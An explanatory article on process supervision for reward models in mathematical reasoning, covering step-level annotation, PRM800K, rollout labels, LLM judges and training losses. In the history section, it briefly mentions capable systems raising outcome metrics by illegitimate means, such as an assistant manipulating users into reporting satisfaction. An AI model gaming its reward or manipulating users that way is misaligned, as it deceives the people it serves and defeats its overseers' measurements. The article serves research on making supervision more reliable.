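# Process supervision: training reward models from step-level annotations of reasoning

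## What is a reward model, and what does grading steps add?

A reward model scores what another model writes. Process supervision trains the reward model on grades that people or programs give to each step of a worked solution. The alternative, outcome supervision, trains it only on whether the final answer is right. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a language model can write out its working line by line and finish with an answer. A step is a line that a grader can judge right or wrong. A solution is the whole sequence from problem to answer, which papers also call a path, trace or trajectory.

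A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same problem put to it several times brings back different solutions. Suppose the problem is this: pens cost 2 dollars for three; what do 12 pens and a 1-dollar bag cost? The answer is 9 dollars. Four solutions might look like this:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
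| B | 12 minus 8 gives 4 groups | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| C | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 + 1 = 10 |
| D | 12 × 3 = 36 groups | 36 × 2 = 72 | 72 + 1 = 73 |

Every step of solution A is correct. B reaches the right price, but its first step subtracts 8 from the number of pens for no reason and gets 4 by luck. C is correct until the last addition. D multiplies where it should divide, which leads to an absurd price.

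### Scores and their uses

A reward model takes a problem and a solution and returns a numerical score. Developers usually build one by starting from a language model and adding a small layer that converts the language model's internal state at the end of the text into the score, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In mathematics, a simple program can grade a solution by comparing its final answer with an answer key, but only if somebody already has the answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models from such programs because a reward model can also score solutions to new problems. The reward model needs the answer key only for its training labels.

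Most of the studies use problems from two datasets, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI released it with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and judged that a bright middle-school pupil could solve every problem. MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and each has a final answer that a program can check.

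The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved between 3 and 7 percent of MATH. The strongest models now come close to a perfect score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 do not report a result on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Both datasets are still useful for studying reward models, because their answers are easy to check and their solutions divide naturally into lines.

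Reward models have two main uses, one of which is selecting among solutions. In best-of-N, the language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues did this on GSM8K with N set at 100 and a reward model they called a verifier. It improved accuracy about as much as making the language model 30 times larger would have. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose until N reached 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that as N grows, so does the chance that the verifier gives a wrong solution an undeservedly high score.

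The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. The model writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and an update to the language model makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for moving away from the model that training started with. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. Errors in the reward model matter more here than in best-of-N selection, where a bad choice affects only one answer, because a bad reward repeated often enough changes how the model approaches every later problem.

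### From comparisons to scores

Many reward models learn from comparisons. A person or a rule marks one of two solutions to the same problem as the better one, which makes a preference pair. The standard link between such choices and numerical scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of solutions A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

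A score gap of 1 in A's favour gives a 73 percent probability that A is preferred. Adding ten to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so a score from such a model means little without another score for the same problem to compare it with. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people chose between pairs of short video clips, likens the formula to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

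Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score for a solution. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected solution higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred solution's score rises above the rejected one's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the pairs to make the preferred solution more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A solution's score is then implicit in the language model and equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model.

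Both methods use judgments of whole solutions. A step grade covers only one line, so using step grades with either method first requires a rule for choosing the better of two solutions from the grades of their steps.

### Answer-only and step-by-step grading

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step and, in the basic case, learns from a grade on each step. An ORM can also score every step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained both kinds to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and only the training labels differed. The ORM's label at each step records whether the finished solution reached the right answer, so the model learns to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. The PRM's label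 records whether the steps so far are right.

Because Solution C ends at 10, an ORM trained in this way gets the label "incorrect" after all three steps, including the two that are right. A PRM gets "correct", "correct", "incorrect". An ORM can still learn that dividing 12 by 3 is usually a good start, but only by averaging over many thousands of solutions.

The terms are looser in practice than these definitions suggest. A reward model can learn from pairs of solutions in which the one with the right answer is preferred to the one with a wrong answer. It learns only from outcomes, but Lambert would class it as a Bradley-Terry model rather than an ORM because it learns from comparisons. Some recent PRMs are trained without step-level annotations. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model grade every step and then give a verdict on the answer,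 but rewards it only for the verdict. The reasoning is that if checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, training on verdicts alone will also improve the checking.

For the four pen solutions, the two ways of grading give these results:

| Solution | Final answer | Answer-only grade | Step grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Right | All three steps right |
| B | 9 | Right | First mistake at step 1 |
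| C | 10 | Wrong | First mistake at step 3 |
| D | 73 | Wrong | First mistake at step 1 |

According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), both kinds of grading show that a correct solution has no mistakes. If a solution is wrong, the answer-only grade shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step grades show where it is. For example, an answer-only grader gives C and D the same mark, although one needs a single sum corrected and the other went wrong at the start.

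B does not fit, because its answer is correct but not all of its steps are graded correct. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in automatic grading, since a program that checks only the final answer will pass a solution that reached it by bad reasoning. If best-of-N picks B, somebody who only wants the price of the pens loses nothing, but a pupil who wants to learn the method is badly served. Uesato and colleagues also point out that a wrong step behind a right answer is harder to filter out than a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, rewarding B for its answer also rewards the mistaken step of subtracting 8.

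Solutions like B do occur. Uesato and colleagues call a wrong step behind a right answer a trace error, and they give an example from a model they trained only on final answers. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, but in an earlier step it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

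Estimates of how common such errors are depend heavily on how strictly one judges. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 solutions from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. On GSM8K, between 44 and 63 percent of the right answers had flawed reasoning by this measure. The model with the highest rate may have written more, which leaves more room for mistakes, and a solution that scores 0.79 does not necessarily contain an error as serious as B's. The figures are better evidence that the problem is widespread in small models than of exactly how widespread it is.

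A model may also reach a right answer by remembering it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined solutions that reach the right answer despite a break in the logic. When the researchers made the models answer without any working, the right answer was among the top candidates in 83 percent of these cases. Guessing accounts for some of that, since certain problems have few plausible answers, but the paper concludes that the models had probably memorised many of the answers during their initial training. If so, the written steps contributed little to the result, and grading only the answer is a poor way to judge them.

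### Where the idea came from

The general argument for supervising steps came before the experiments. Ought's essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, April 2022) places machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those built from steps that people understand and supervise directly to those trained as a whole to produce good final results. Ought, a research organisation, was building an AI research assistant at the time, and its concern was much wider than arithmetic. One of the essay's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from.

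Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for supervising process rather than outcomes. First, in tasks such as long-range forecasting or policy, outcomes arrive too late or never, which leaves only the process to supervise. Second, any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and a sufficiently capable system may learn to raise it by illegitimate means. They credited the new ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They conceded that training the whole system for results will almost always do better on any single metric, so developers will be under pressure to stop supervising process. Writers on AI safety took up this broader proposal, which is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", as *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes.

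Later in 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K to run what they believed to be the first empirical study framed in these terms. They cautioned that mathematics is a special case because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so training for correct answers also encourages correct steps. In other settings, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

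OpenAI's study followed in 2023. Lightman and colleagues started from a more capable model, collected far more human grades, and used the harder problems of MATH. They also narrowed the question by keeping the model that wrote the solutions fixed at each scale, with no reinforcement learning, and judging each reward model by how often the solution it picked in best-of-N had the right final answer.

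## How are the steps graded, and by whom?

The early studies paid people to grade steps. DeepMind's annotators graded 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems, and OpenAI's labellers graded about 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Human grades are expensive, so most later researchers turned to automatic ones. A person judges whether a step is right, whereas the most common automatic method estimates whether a language model can still reach the right answer from that step.

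### Marking the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and a model's solution. The annotator had to identify the first step with a major mistake, if any. A step counted as a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if the correct solution could no longer be reached "without undoing that step". The second condition covers steps that are true but lead to a later error. In the pen problem, "each pen costs about 67 cents" is true, but multiplying 67 cents by 12 gives 8.04 dollars instead of 8.

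The researchers used that single mark to label every step. They labelled the steps before it "correct", and the marked step and everything after it "incorrect". This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To make the most of a small budget, they used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and took three solutions to each.

Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the screening test, which required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers then had a fifth of the training problems graded twice and dropped annotators whose agreement with others was below 75 percent. This removed four of the 21 annotators and about 20 percent of the data. A manual check showed that when these four disagreed with other annotators, they were usually the ones in error.

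The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92 percent of the time. That figure slightly overstates their agreement, because it comes from the same problems that the researchers had used to decide which annotators to drop. Agreement was much weaker on solutions with a right final answer, which the study used to count trace errors. Two annotators gave the same verdict on the whole solution 87 percent of the time, but most of these solutions contained no error, and people who nearly always answer "correct" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.34 here, compared with 0.915 for finding the first wrong step in the training data.

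Uesato and colleagues think this is because mistakes are usually clear-cut when the final answer is wrong but can be subtle when it is right. Some disagreements were also over trivial details. One annotator failed a solution about starfish and sea horses because it had a blank line before the answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

### The three grades in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues published OpenAI's step grades as a dataset called PRM800K. Its labellers chose between three grades:

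| Grade | Definition | Example from the pen problem |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, and easy to verify | "We need the total price" |
| Positive | Everything that neutral requires, plus progress towards the solution | "12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups" |
| Negative | Any other step | "12 × 3 = 36 groups" |

A true step can still be graded "negative" if it is a foolish thing to try or too hard to check. Labellers in the main phase had instructions to reject any step they needed pencil and paper to confirm. The meaning of "neutral" is less clear. The paper's main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones, while the labelling instructions reserve it for correct steps that make no progress. Lightman and colleagues kept the category so they could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

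The labellers saw the correct final answer but, unlike DeepMind's annotators, no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld the solution to avoid biasing labellers towards one route through the problem, and thought that the answer alone could help them notice their own misunderstandings. Seeing the answer also lets labellers know that a solution with a wrong final answer contains a mistake, and they may look less hard for mistakes when the final answer is right.

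Before the main phase, every labeller had to grade 30 screening questions and match the researchers' grades at least 75 percent of the time. After that, each round of collection included 10 to 20 hidden test problems, and the researchers removed labellers whose work declined too much. The researchers collected 1,085,590 grades on 101,599 solutions. Excluding the quality-control questions and the tasks that labellers could not finish left about 800,000 grades on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

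A 75 percent threshold allows many mistakes. Nobody seems to have published an audit of the errors in PRM800K, although later researchers treat its grades as correct when they check automatic ones.

### Choosing which solutions to grade

OpenAI collected the grades in two phases. In phase 1, the model proposed several alternative next steps at each point and the labeller graded all of them. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. If every alternative was negative, the labeller could write a step instead. The process was slow, the alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions contained many reasonable but useless steps in a row. Phase 1 supplied only about 40,000 grades, or 5 percent of the total.

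In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller stopped at the first negative step. The researchers ran ten rounds and retrained the PRM between them. In each round, their best PRM so far scored many solutions to every problem, and the labellers received the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues call these "convincing wrong-answer solutions". The wrong answer means that the solution contains a mistake, and the high score means that the PRM missed it, so a labeller who finds the mistake is correcting a known fault in the reward model.

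The phases produced very different data:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps that are correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Phase 1 has a higher share of correct solutions than phase 2 but a lower share of correct steps, probably because its labellers graded many bad alternative steps while the solution itself continued from good ones. Most phase 2 solutions fail, but a convincing wrong solution usually has a long run of good steps before the mistake.

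The selection also left PRM800K with few solutions like B, which contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Phase 2 deliberately excluded solutions with right answers, except for some that the researchers added by hand and some that the answer checker had misjudged. This shortage affects the preferences that a reward model learns from the data.

Choosing examples by what the current model gets wrong is called active learning. Lightman and colleagues estimate that it made their grading about 2.6 times as data-efficient as grading randomly chosen solutions. Collecting human grades both ways was too expensive, so they based the estimate on a simulation in which their large PRM did the grading instead of people. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers then picked a set made up of 80 percent the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers and 20 percent the highest-scoring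 of the rest. They trained new small PRMs on sets of different sizes and compared how fast accuracy rose with and without this selection.

The largest selected set did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because it included a fifth of the available solutions and so lacked variety. Retraining the selecting model between rounds, as the real collection did, was unstable in the simulation and did not improve results. The 2.6 figure therefore supports showing graders convincing wrong answers, but not the ten rounds of retraining.

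### Why grading stops at the first error

The two protocols follow slightly different forms of the first-error convention. In phase 2, PRM800K's labellers left every step after the first wrong one ungraded, while Uesato and colleagues counted those later steps as incorrect.

In one PRM800K record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model's solution has 16 steps. The labeller graded the first two steps neutral and the third negative, because it factorises 200,000 wrongly, and stopped there. The labeller therefore never graded a later step, which correctly lists 7 and 14 as the only multiples of 7 up to 20.

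Lightman and colleagues give two practical reasons for stopping at the first mistake. First, it keeps the amount of grading work similar for outcome and process supervision, because a grader who can't just check the final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct. Second, it makes the two easier to compare, because grades beyond the first mistake would add to the information advantage that process supervision already has.

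Steps that follow an error can also be hard to grade. In step 2 of solution D, "36 × 2 = 72", the multiplication is right and follows from the step before. But there are no 36 groups of pens, so 72 dollars is not the price of anything in the problem. A grader could reasonably mark the step right or wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that steps after an error inherit it, so the correctness of each one on its own is ill-defined. They instead grade prefixes, where a prefix is the solution from the start up to a given step. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so once one prefix is wrong, every longer one is too. This is effectively the labelling that Uesato and colleagues used, but with a clearer explanation of what the labels mean. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only the position of the first error for much the same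 reason.

Graders can continue past an error if they have a rule for deciding which later steps depend on it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a set of test cases for finding mistakes in reasoning about sound recordings, has such a rule. A later step that makes no new mistake counts as correct if it does not rely on the earlier error, or if it corrects or abandons that error. A step that builds on the error receives the same error label as the original mistake. The grader must therefore work out which earlier claims each step uses, which takes more time and judgment than finding one mistake.

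The first-error convention can give identical grades to solutions with different final answers. Pen solutions B and D both go wrong at step 1, so each gets "incorrect" three times under DeepMind's protocol and a single negative grade under OpenAI's, although only B ends at the right price. B's last two lines are also identical to A's, where they count as correct. A dependency rule might separate B from D, since B's claim that there are 4 groups is true even though the subtraction behind it makes no sense.

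### Automatic grades from fresh continuations

Most automatic grading asks what happens next instead of whether the step is right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they gave a language model the problem and the solution up to that step, and had it write N fresh continuations. A program then compared each final answer with the answer key. If k of the N continuations are right, the step gets one of two rollout labels:

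hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

soft label = k / N

Math-Shepherd labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without human graders, sampling eight completions from each step. The method still needs an answer key to check the completions' final answers.

Suppose eight continuations from steps in the pen solutions turn out as follows (the counts are invented):

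| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Human grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, step 1: 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups | 8 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| C, step 3: 8 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| B, step 1: 12 minus 8 gives 4 groups | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | Wrong |
| D, step 1: 12 × 3 = 36 groups | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | Wrong |

The labels for C match the human grades. B's first step gets a good label because 4 happens to be the right number, and a continuation only has to multiply by 2 and add 1. D's first step gets a good hard label because one continuation corrected the mistake by starting again. Both labels are false positives. A false negative occurs when a step is right but the model fails to finish the problem from there, which is more likely on hard problems.

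Sampling more continuations does not remove these errors. If the model reaches the right answer from some step 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 57 percent with 8 continuations and more than 99 percent with 64. The extra continuations help if the step was right and the rest of the problem was hard, but if the step was wrong and the model occasionally repairs it, they make a false positive almost certain. The soft label settles near 0.1 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a right step with a hard remainder from a wrong step that the model sometimes repairs.

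Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trace the trouble to a confusion between correctness and future success. A PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, but rollout labels train it to predict whether the solution will succeed, which is the job of a value model in reinforcement learning. That success depends on who continues the solution, so the same step can get a good label from a strong model and a bad one from a weak model.

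### How often rollout labels are wrong

Wang and colleagues graded 160 steps from GSM8K by hand to check their labels. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels matched 86 percent of the human grades. As they added more continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human grades, but reward models trained on them performed about the same. The labels also got worse when the questions behind the 160 steps were removed from the training data of the model that wrote the continuations. This suggests that the method works best on problems in that model's training data.

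Rollout labels match human grades much less often on harder material. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with the human grades in PRM800K's test set. Labels from seven language models matched between 61 and 67 percent of the grades, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Larger models did not always produce better labels. Those from a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters matched 63.1 percent of the grades, while those from a mathematical model with 1.5 billion matched 65.5 percent. A more capable model fails less often after a right step, but it may also recover from more wrong steps, which are then labelled as right.

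The gap between 86 percent and these figures is too large for the small size of the first sample to explain. GSM8K is easy, whereas PRM800K consists mostly of solutions to competition problems, and researchers chose most of those solutions because their mistakes were hard to spot. Some of the mismatch also comes from different definitions of a good step. PRM800K's labellers could reject a true step because it was hard to verify, even though a model may reach the right answer from it. The labellers' own mistakes also count against the rollout labels. The figures from Xie and colleagues therefore measure disagreement with one set of human grades, and the true error rate of rollout labels could be lower.

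Xie and colleagues tried to remove the two types of error separately. For false positives, a second language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the one being graded. If so, that continuation no longer counts as a success. This raised agreement with the human grades to between 67 and 71 percent. A similar check would not identify false negatives, because a later failure is no evidence that the earlier step was wrong. For those, the researchers train a PRM on the labels, replace any label that differs too much from the PRM's score, and train again. They argue that after the first correction, a strong disagreement is more likely to reflect a bad label than a bad prediction. However, if the PRM is confidently wrong, this procedure will add its error to the labels.

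Steps with only one or two successful continuations are especially doubtful. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), on reward models that handle images as well as text, finds that such steps behave like wrong steps mislabeled as correct, because the few successes are often accidental. Even so, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. They tested thresholds from one success in eight to seven in eight, and their reward models got worse as the threshold rose.

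The results are compatible if the doubtful group contains both repaired mistakes and correct steps on hard problems. A low threshold then labels the mistakes as correct, and a high one labels the correct steps as wrong. Leaving the doubtful steps out of the training data would avoid both errors.

### Language models as graders

A language model can also grade a step directly, by reading it and deciding whether it is correct, much as a human annotator would. Such a model can reject B's first step even though the step leads to the right price. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, grade the same 860,000 solutions that they had labelled with rollouts. Reward models trained on its grades were better at locating mistakes than those trained on the rollout labels, though training on a smaller set of human grades from PRM800K worked better still.

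Evidence on the accuracy of such judges comes from varied tasks. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one to grade systems that search for documents before answering a question. Members of the research team regraded 50 solutions by hand and agreed with the judge on 84 percent of the steps. They also had a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.7, regrade 500 samples under the same instructions. The two models' grades agreed most closely on whether an answer was correct and whether a search was good. They agreed less closely on reasoning steps, which are the closest equivalent to a line of mathematics but made up only a tenth of the sample.

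Human experts sometimes agree with each other no more often than this. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), which covers medical reasoning, two physicians independently marked 5,763 steps for errors and agreed on 84.7 percent of them. That figure may overstate their agreement, since both started from the same machine-made grades and agreed automatically whenever both accepted them. In fields where experts disagree this often, an 84 percent match with human grades may be close to the best a judge can do. Judges have more room to improve in arithmetic, where DeepMind's annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92 percent of the time.

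### Keeping only the labels that agree

Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods. Their consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and the judge place the first error at the same step. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions passed. A reward model trained on the filtered set was about as good at locating mistakes as one trained on the judge's grades for the full set. The filter reduces only the amount of training data, because rollouts and the judge still have to grade every solution.

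*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) has since applied a stricter version of the filter outside mathematics, to models that write software tests. It discarded a whole solution if the two sources disagreed on any step. This left 69,400 of the 165,700 step labels, or 42 percent. Good and bad steps stayed fairly balanced, at 54 and 46 percent.

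However, the filter discards most of the trace errors that the judge catches and keeps those that it misses. When a solution ends in the right answer, hard rollout labels rarely mark any of its steps as wrong, because the solution itself shows that the right answer is reachable from each step, and one success in eight is enough for a good label. If the judge correctly objects to B's first step, the two sources disagree and the filter discards B, but if the judge misses the mistake, they agree and B enters the training data as a flawless solution.

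The damage seems limited. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty working. The smaller of the two models they released still found the faulty step about half the time, more often than the other open models they compared it with. It had probably learned to recognise many mistakes from solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

### Cheaper labels

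Rollouts are cheaper than people but still costly. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 of them. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid writing continuations at all. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so they measure how much a step changes the probability of the right answer, and subtract the average change for several wrong answers:

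score = [log p(right answer | problem, step) − log p(right answer | problem)] − average of [log p(wrong answer | problem, step) − log p(wrong answer | problem)]

Suppose a step in the pen problem raises the probability of "9" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of one wrong answer, "10", from 0.2 to 0.1. With natural logarithms, the score is 1.10 − (−0.69), or about 1.79. A step that changes neither probability scores zero.

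The method took 84 percent less time than eight rollouts per step and required the model to generate 98 percent less text. The scores are noisy for the earliest steps, when the model is still far from an answer, so Lee and colleagues also tried a mixture that uses rollouts at the start of a solution. This still saved 70 percent of the time. Like rollout labels, these scores reward a step for making the right answer more likely. B's first step would probably score well, since it supplies the number 4 that the rest of the calculation needs.

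Jia and colleagues use no step labels. They train a model to give every prefix a probability of containing an error, combine these into one probability for the whole solution, and compare that with whether the final answer was right. When they combined the probabilities by taking the highest, which fits the fact that one error is enough to make a solution wrong, the model learned to make a useful prediction only at the last step, which turned it into an ORM. They prevented this by using a weighted average, which gives every prefix some weight but gives more to those with higher error probabilities. The only label is still whether the final answer was right, so B still counts as a solution without errors in the training data.

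## How does a model learn from step grades, and how does it score a whole solution?

The simplest way to train a PRM on step grades is to keep the language model's original task of predicting the next piece of text. Lightman and colleagues trained the model to predict the human grader's label (positive, negative or neutral) at the end of each step. After training, one pass through a solution produces predictions for all of its steps. Classifying steps is very different from continuing a text, and they found that low learning rates, which make each update small, were important for stable training.

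Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the part of the network that predicts words with two small layers that output one number at the end of each step.

### The loss for a single solution

With two possible grades, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. For a solution of n steps, let p_t be the model's probability that step t is correct, and let c_t be 1 if the grade is "correct" and 0 if it is "incorrect". Then

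loss = −(1/n) × sum over t of [c_t log p_t + (1 − c_t) log(1 − p_t)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each step, so the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the true grade. Here is the calculation for pen solution C, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Step of solution C | Grade | Model's probability of "correct" | Probability of the true grade | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
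| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups | Correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 | Correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 8 + 1 = 10 | Incorrect | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The average loss is 0.22. If the model had given the wrong addition a 0.95 probability of being correct, that step's loss would have been 3.00 and the average 1.05. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest influence on training.

The same probabilities also predict where the first error is. Multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the three true grades yields 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.51, the model's probability that the first error is at step 3. It gives 0.05 to a first error at step 1, about 0.10 to one at step 2, and 0.34 to a solution with no errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* writes the standard training objective in this form, as the log-probability of the true position of the first error. This requires p_t to be the probability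 that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. A model that trains only on steps up to the first error learns this probability, because every step it trains on follows only correct steps.

For soft rollout labels, Zhang and colleagues used a different loss, the squared difference between the label and the model's score. Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better after consensus filtering halved the data. They suggest that soft labels blur the distinction a PRM has to learn, since many correct steps get a label below 1.

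### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

Cross-entropy works with labels from any source, but rollout labels make the score a prediction of success instead of a judgment of correctness. According to Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, a model that fitted soft rollout labels perfectly would give the average success of the continuations as its score. If it fitted hard labels perfectly, its score would be the success of the best continuation, which overstates the chance of success.

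The two meanings differ, for example, on B's first step, which should get a correctness score near 0 but a success score near its soft label of 0.875.

On hard problems, the opposite can happen, and a correct step can get the rollout label "incorrect". Lightman and colleagues' language model solved one such problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, in about 0.1 percent of attempts. One solution begins by observing, correctly, that 100 degrees is not a special angle and that the problem will need trigonometric identities, so this step's correctness score should be high. But if the chance of success after this step is still 0.1 percent, the probability that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 0.8 percent, and the rollout label will almost certainly be "incorrect". OpenAI's PRM, trained on human grades, ranked a correct solution to this problem first out of 1,860, of which only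 about two would be right at that success rate. Lightman and colleagues picked the example because it was favourable, but it shows that a correctness score can be used to identify a good solution that the language model rarely finds.

A success score is useful for choosing which of several unfinished solutions to continue, because it estimates how likely the model being used is to finish each one correctly.

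Yuan and colleagues use a third meaning, the change a step makes to the chance of success. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this an advantage. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of solving the pen problem before it writes anything, and the chance after each step of solution C is 1, 1 and 0. The three steps score 0.1, 0 and −1. The second step scores 0 even though it is correct, because success was already certain.

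A reward model can learn to score steps without any step labels. It is trained on final answers and scores a solution as DPO does, by β times the log ratio of the solution's probabilities under the trained and starting models. The same formula applied to one step's text gives that step's score. The estimate of success implied by these scores provably lies between the average outcome across continuations and the outcome of the best continuation, and β determines where in that range it falls.

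### Learning an order among the steps

Cross-entropy treats each step as a separate question. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, argue that this ignores how steps depend on each other, and they train the model to put the steps of a solution in order instead. A Q-value, in reinforcement learning, is the expected benefit of taking an action in a given situation. Li and Li define a step's Q-value through the probability that the solution will reach the right answer after it:

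Q = log(probability / (1 − probability))

A probability of one half gives a Q-value of 0, and higher probabilities give positive values. The ordering of the Q-values depends on the assumption that, after correct steps, an ideal problem-solver's next step is much more likely to be right than wrong, and that the solver reaches the right answer more easily from a correct state than from a wrong one.

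Suppose the next step has a 0.9 chance of being right, and that the chance of eventual success is 0.8 after a right step and 0.1 after a wrong one. Before the step, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A right step raises it by 0.07, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63. Each correct step therefore raises the chance a little, while the first mistake lowers it a lot. After a mistake, the chance keeps falling with every further wrong step, because each one uses up an opportunity to recover. This gives the order

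last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ start of the problem < first correct step < … < last correct step

where ≪ marks the large gap. The loss that Li and Li use in practice is

loss = −(1/|C|) × sum over t from 0 to |C| of log [exp(Q_t) / (exp(Q_0) + … + exp(Q_t) + sum over wrong steps w of exp(Q_w + ζ))]

Here |C| is the number of correct steps, Q_1 to Q_|C| are their values in order, and Q_0, the value at the start of the problem, is fixed at 0. Each fraction is large when a correct step has a higher value than all the wrong steps and the correct steps before it. The loss adds the margin ζ (zeta) to the value of every wrong step, so it is small only when the wrong steps' values are well below those of the correct steps.

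In solution C, suppose the two correct steps have Q-values of 1 and 2, the wrong addition has a Q-value of −4, and ζ is 4. The three fractions are then 0.50, 0.58 and 0.61, and the loss is 0.87. If the model lowers the wrong step's Q-value to −8, the loss falls to 0.37.

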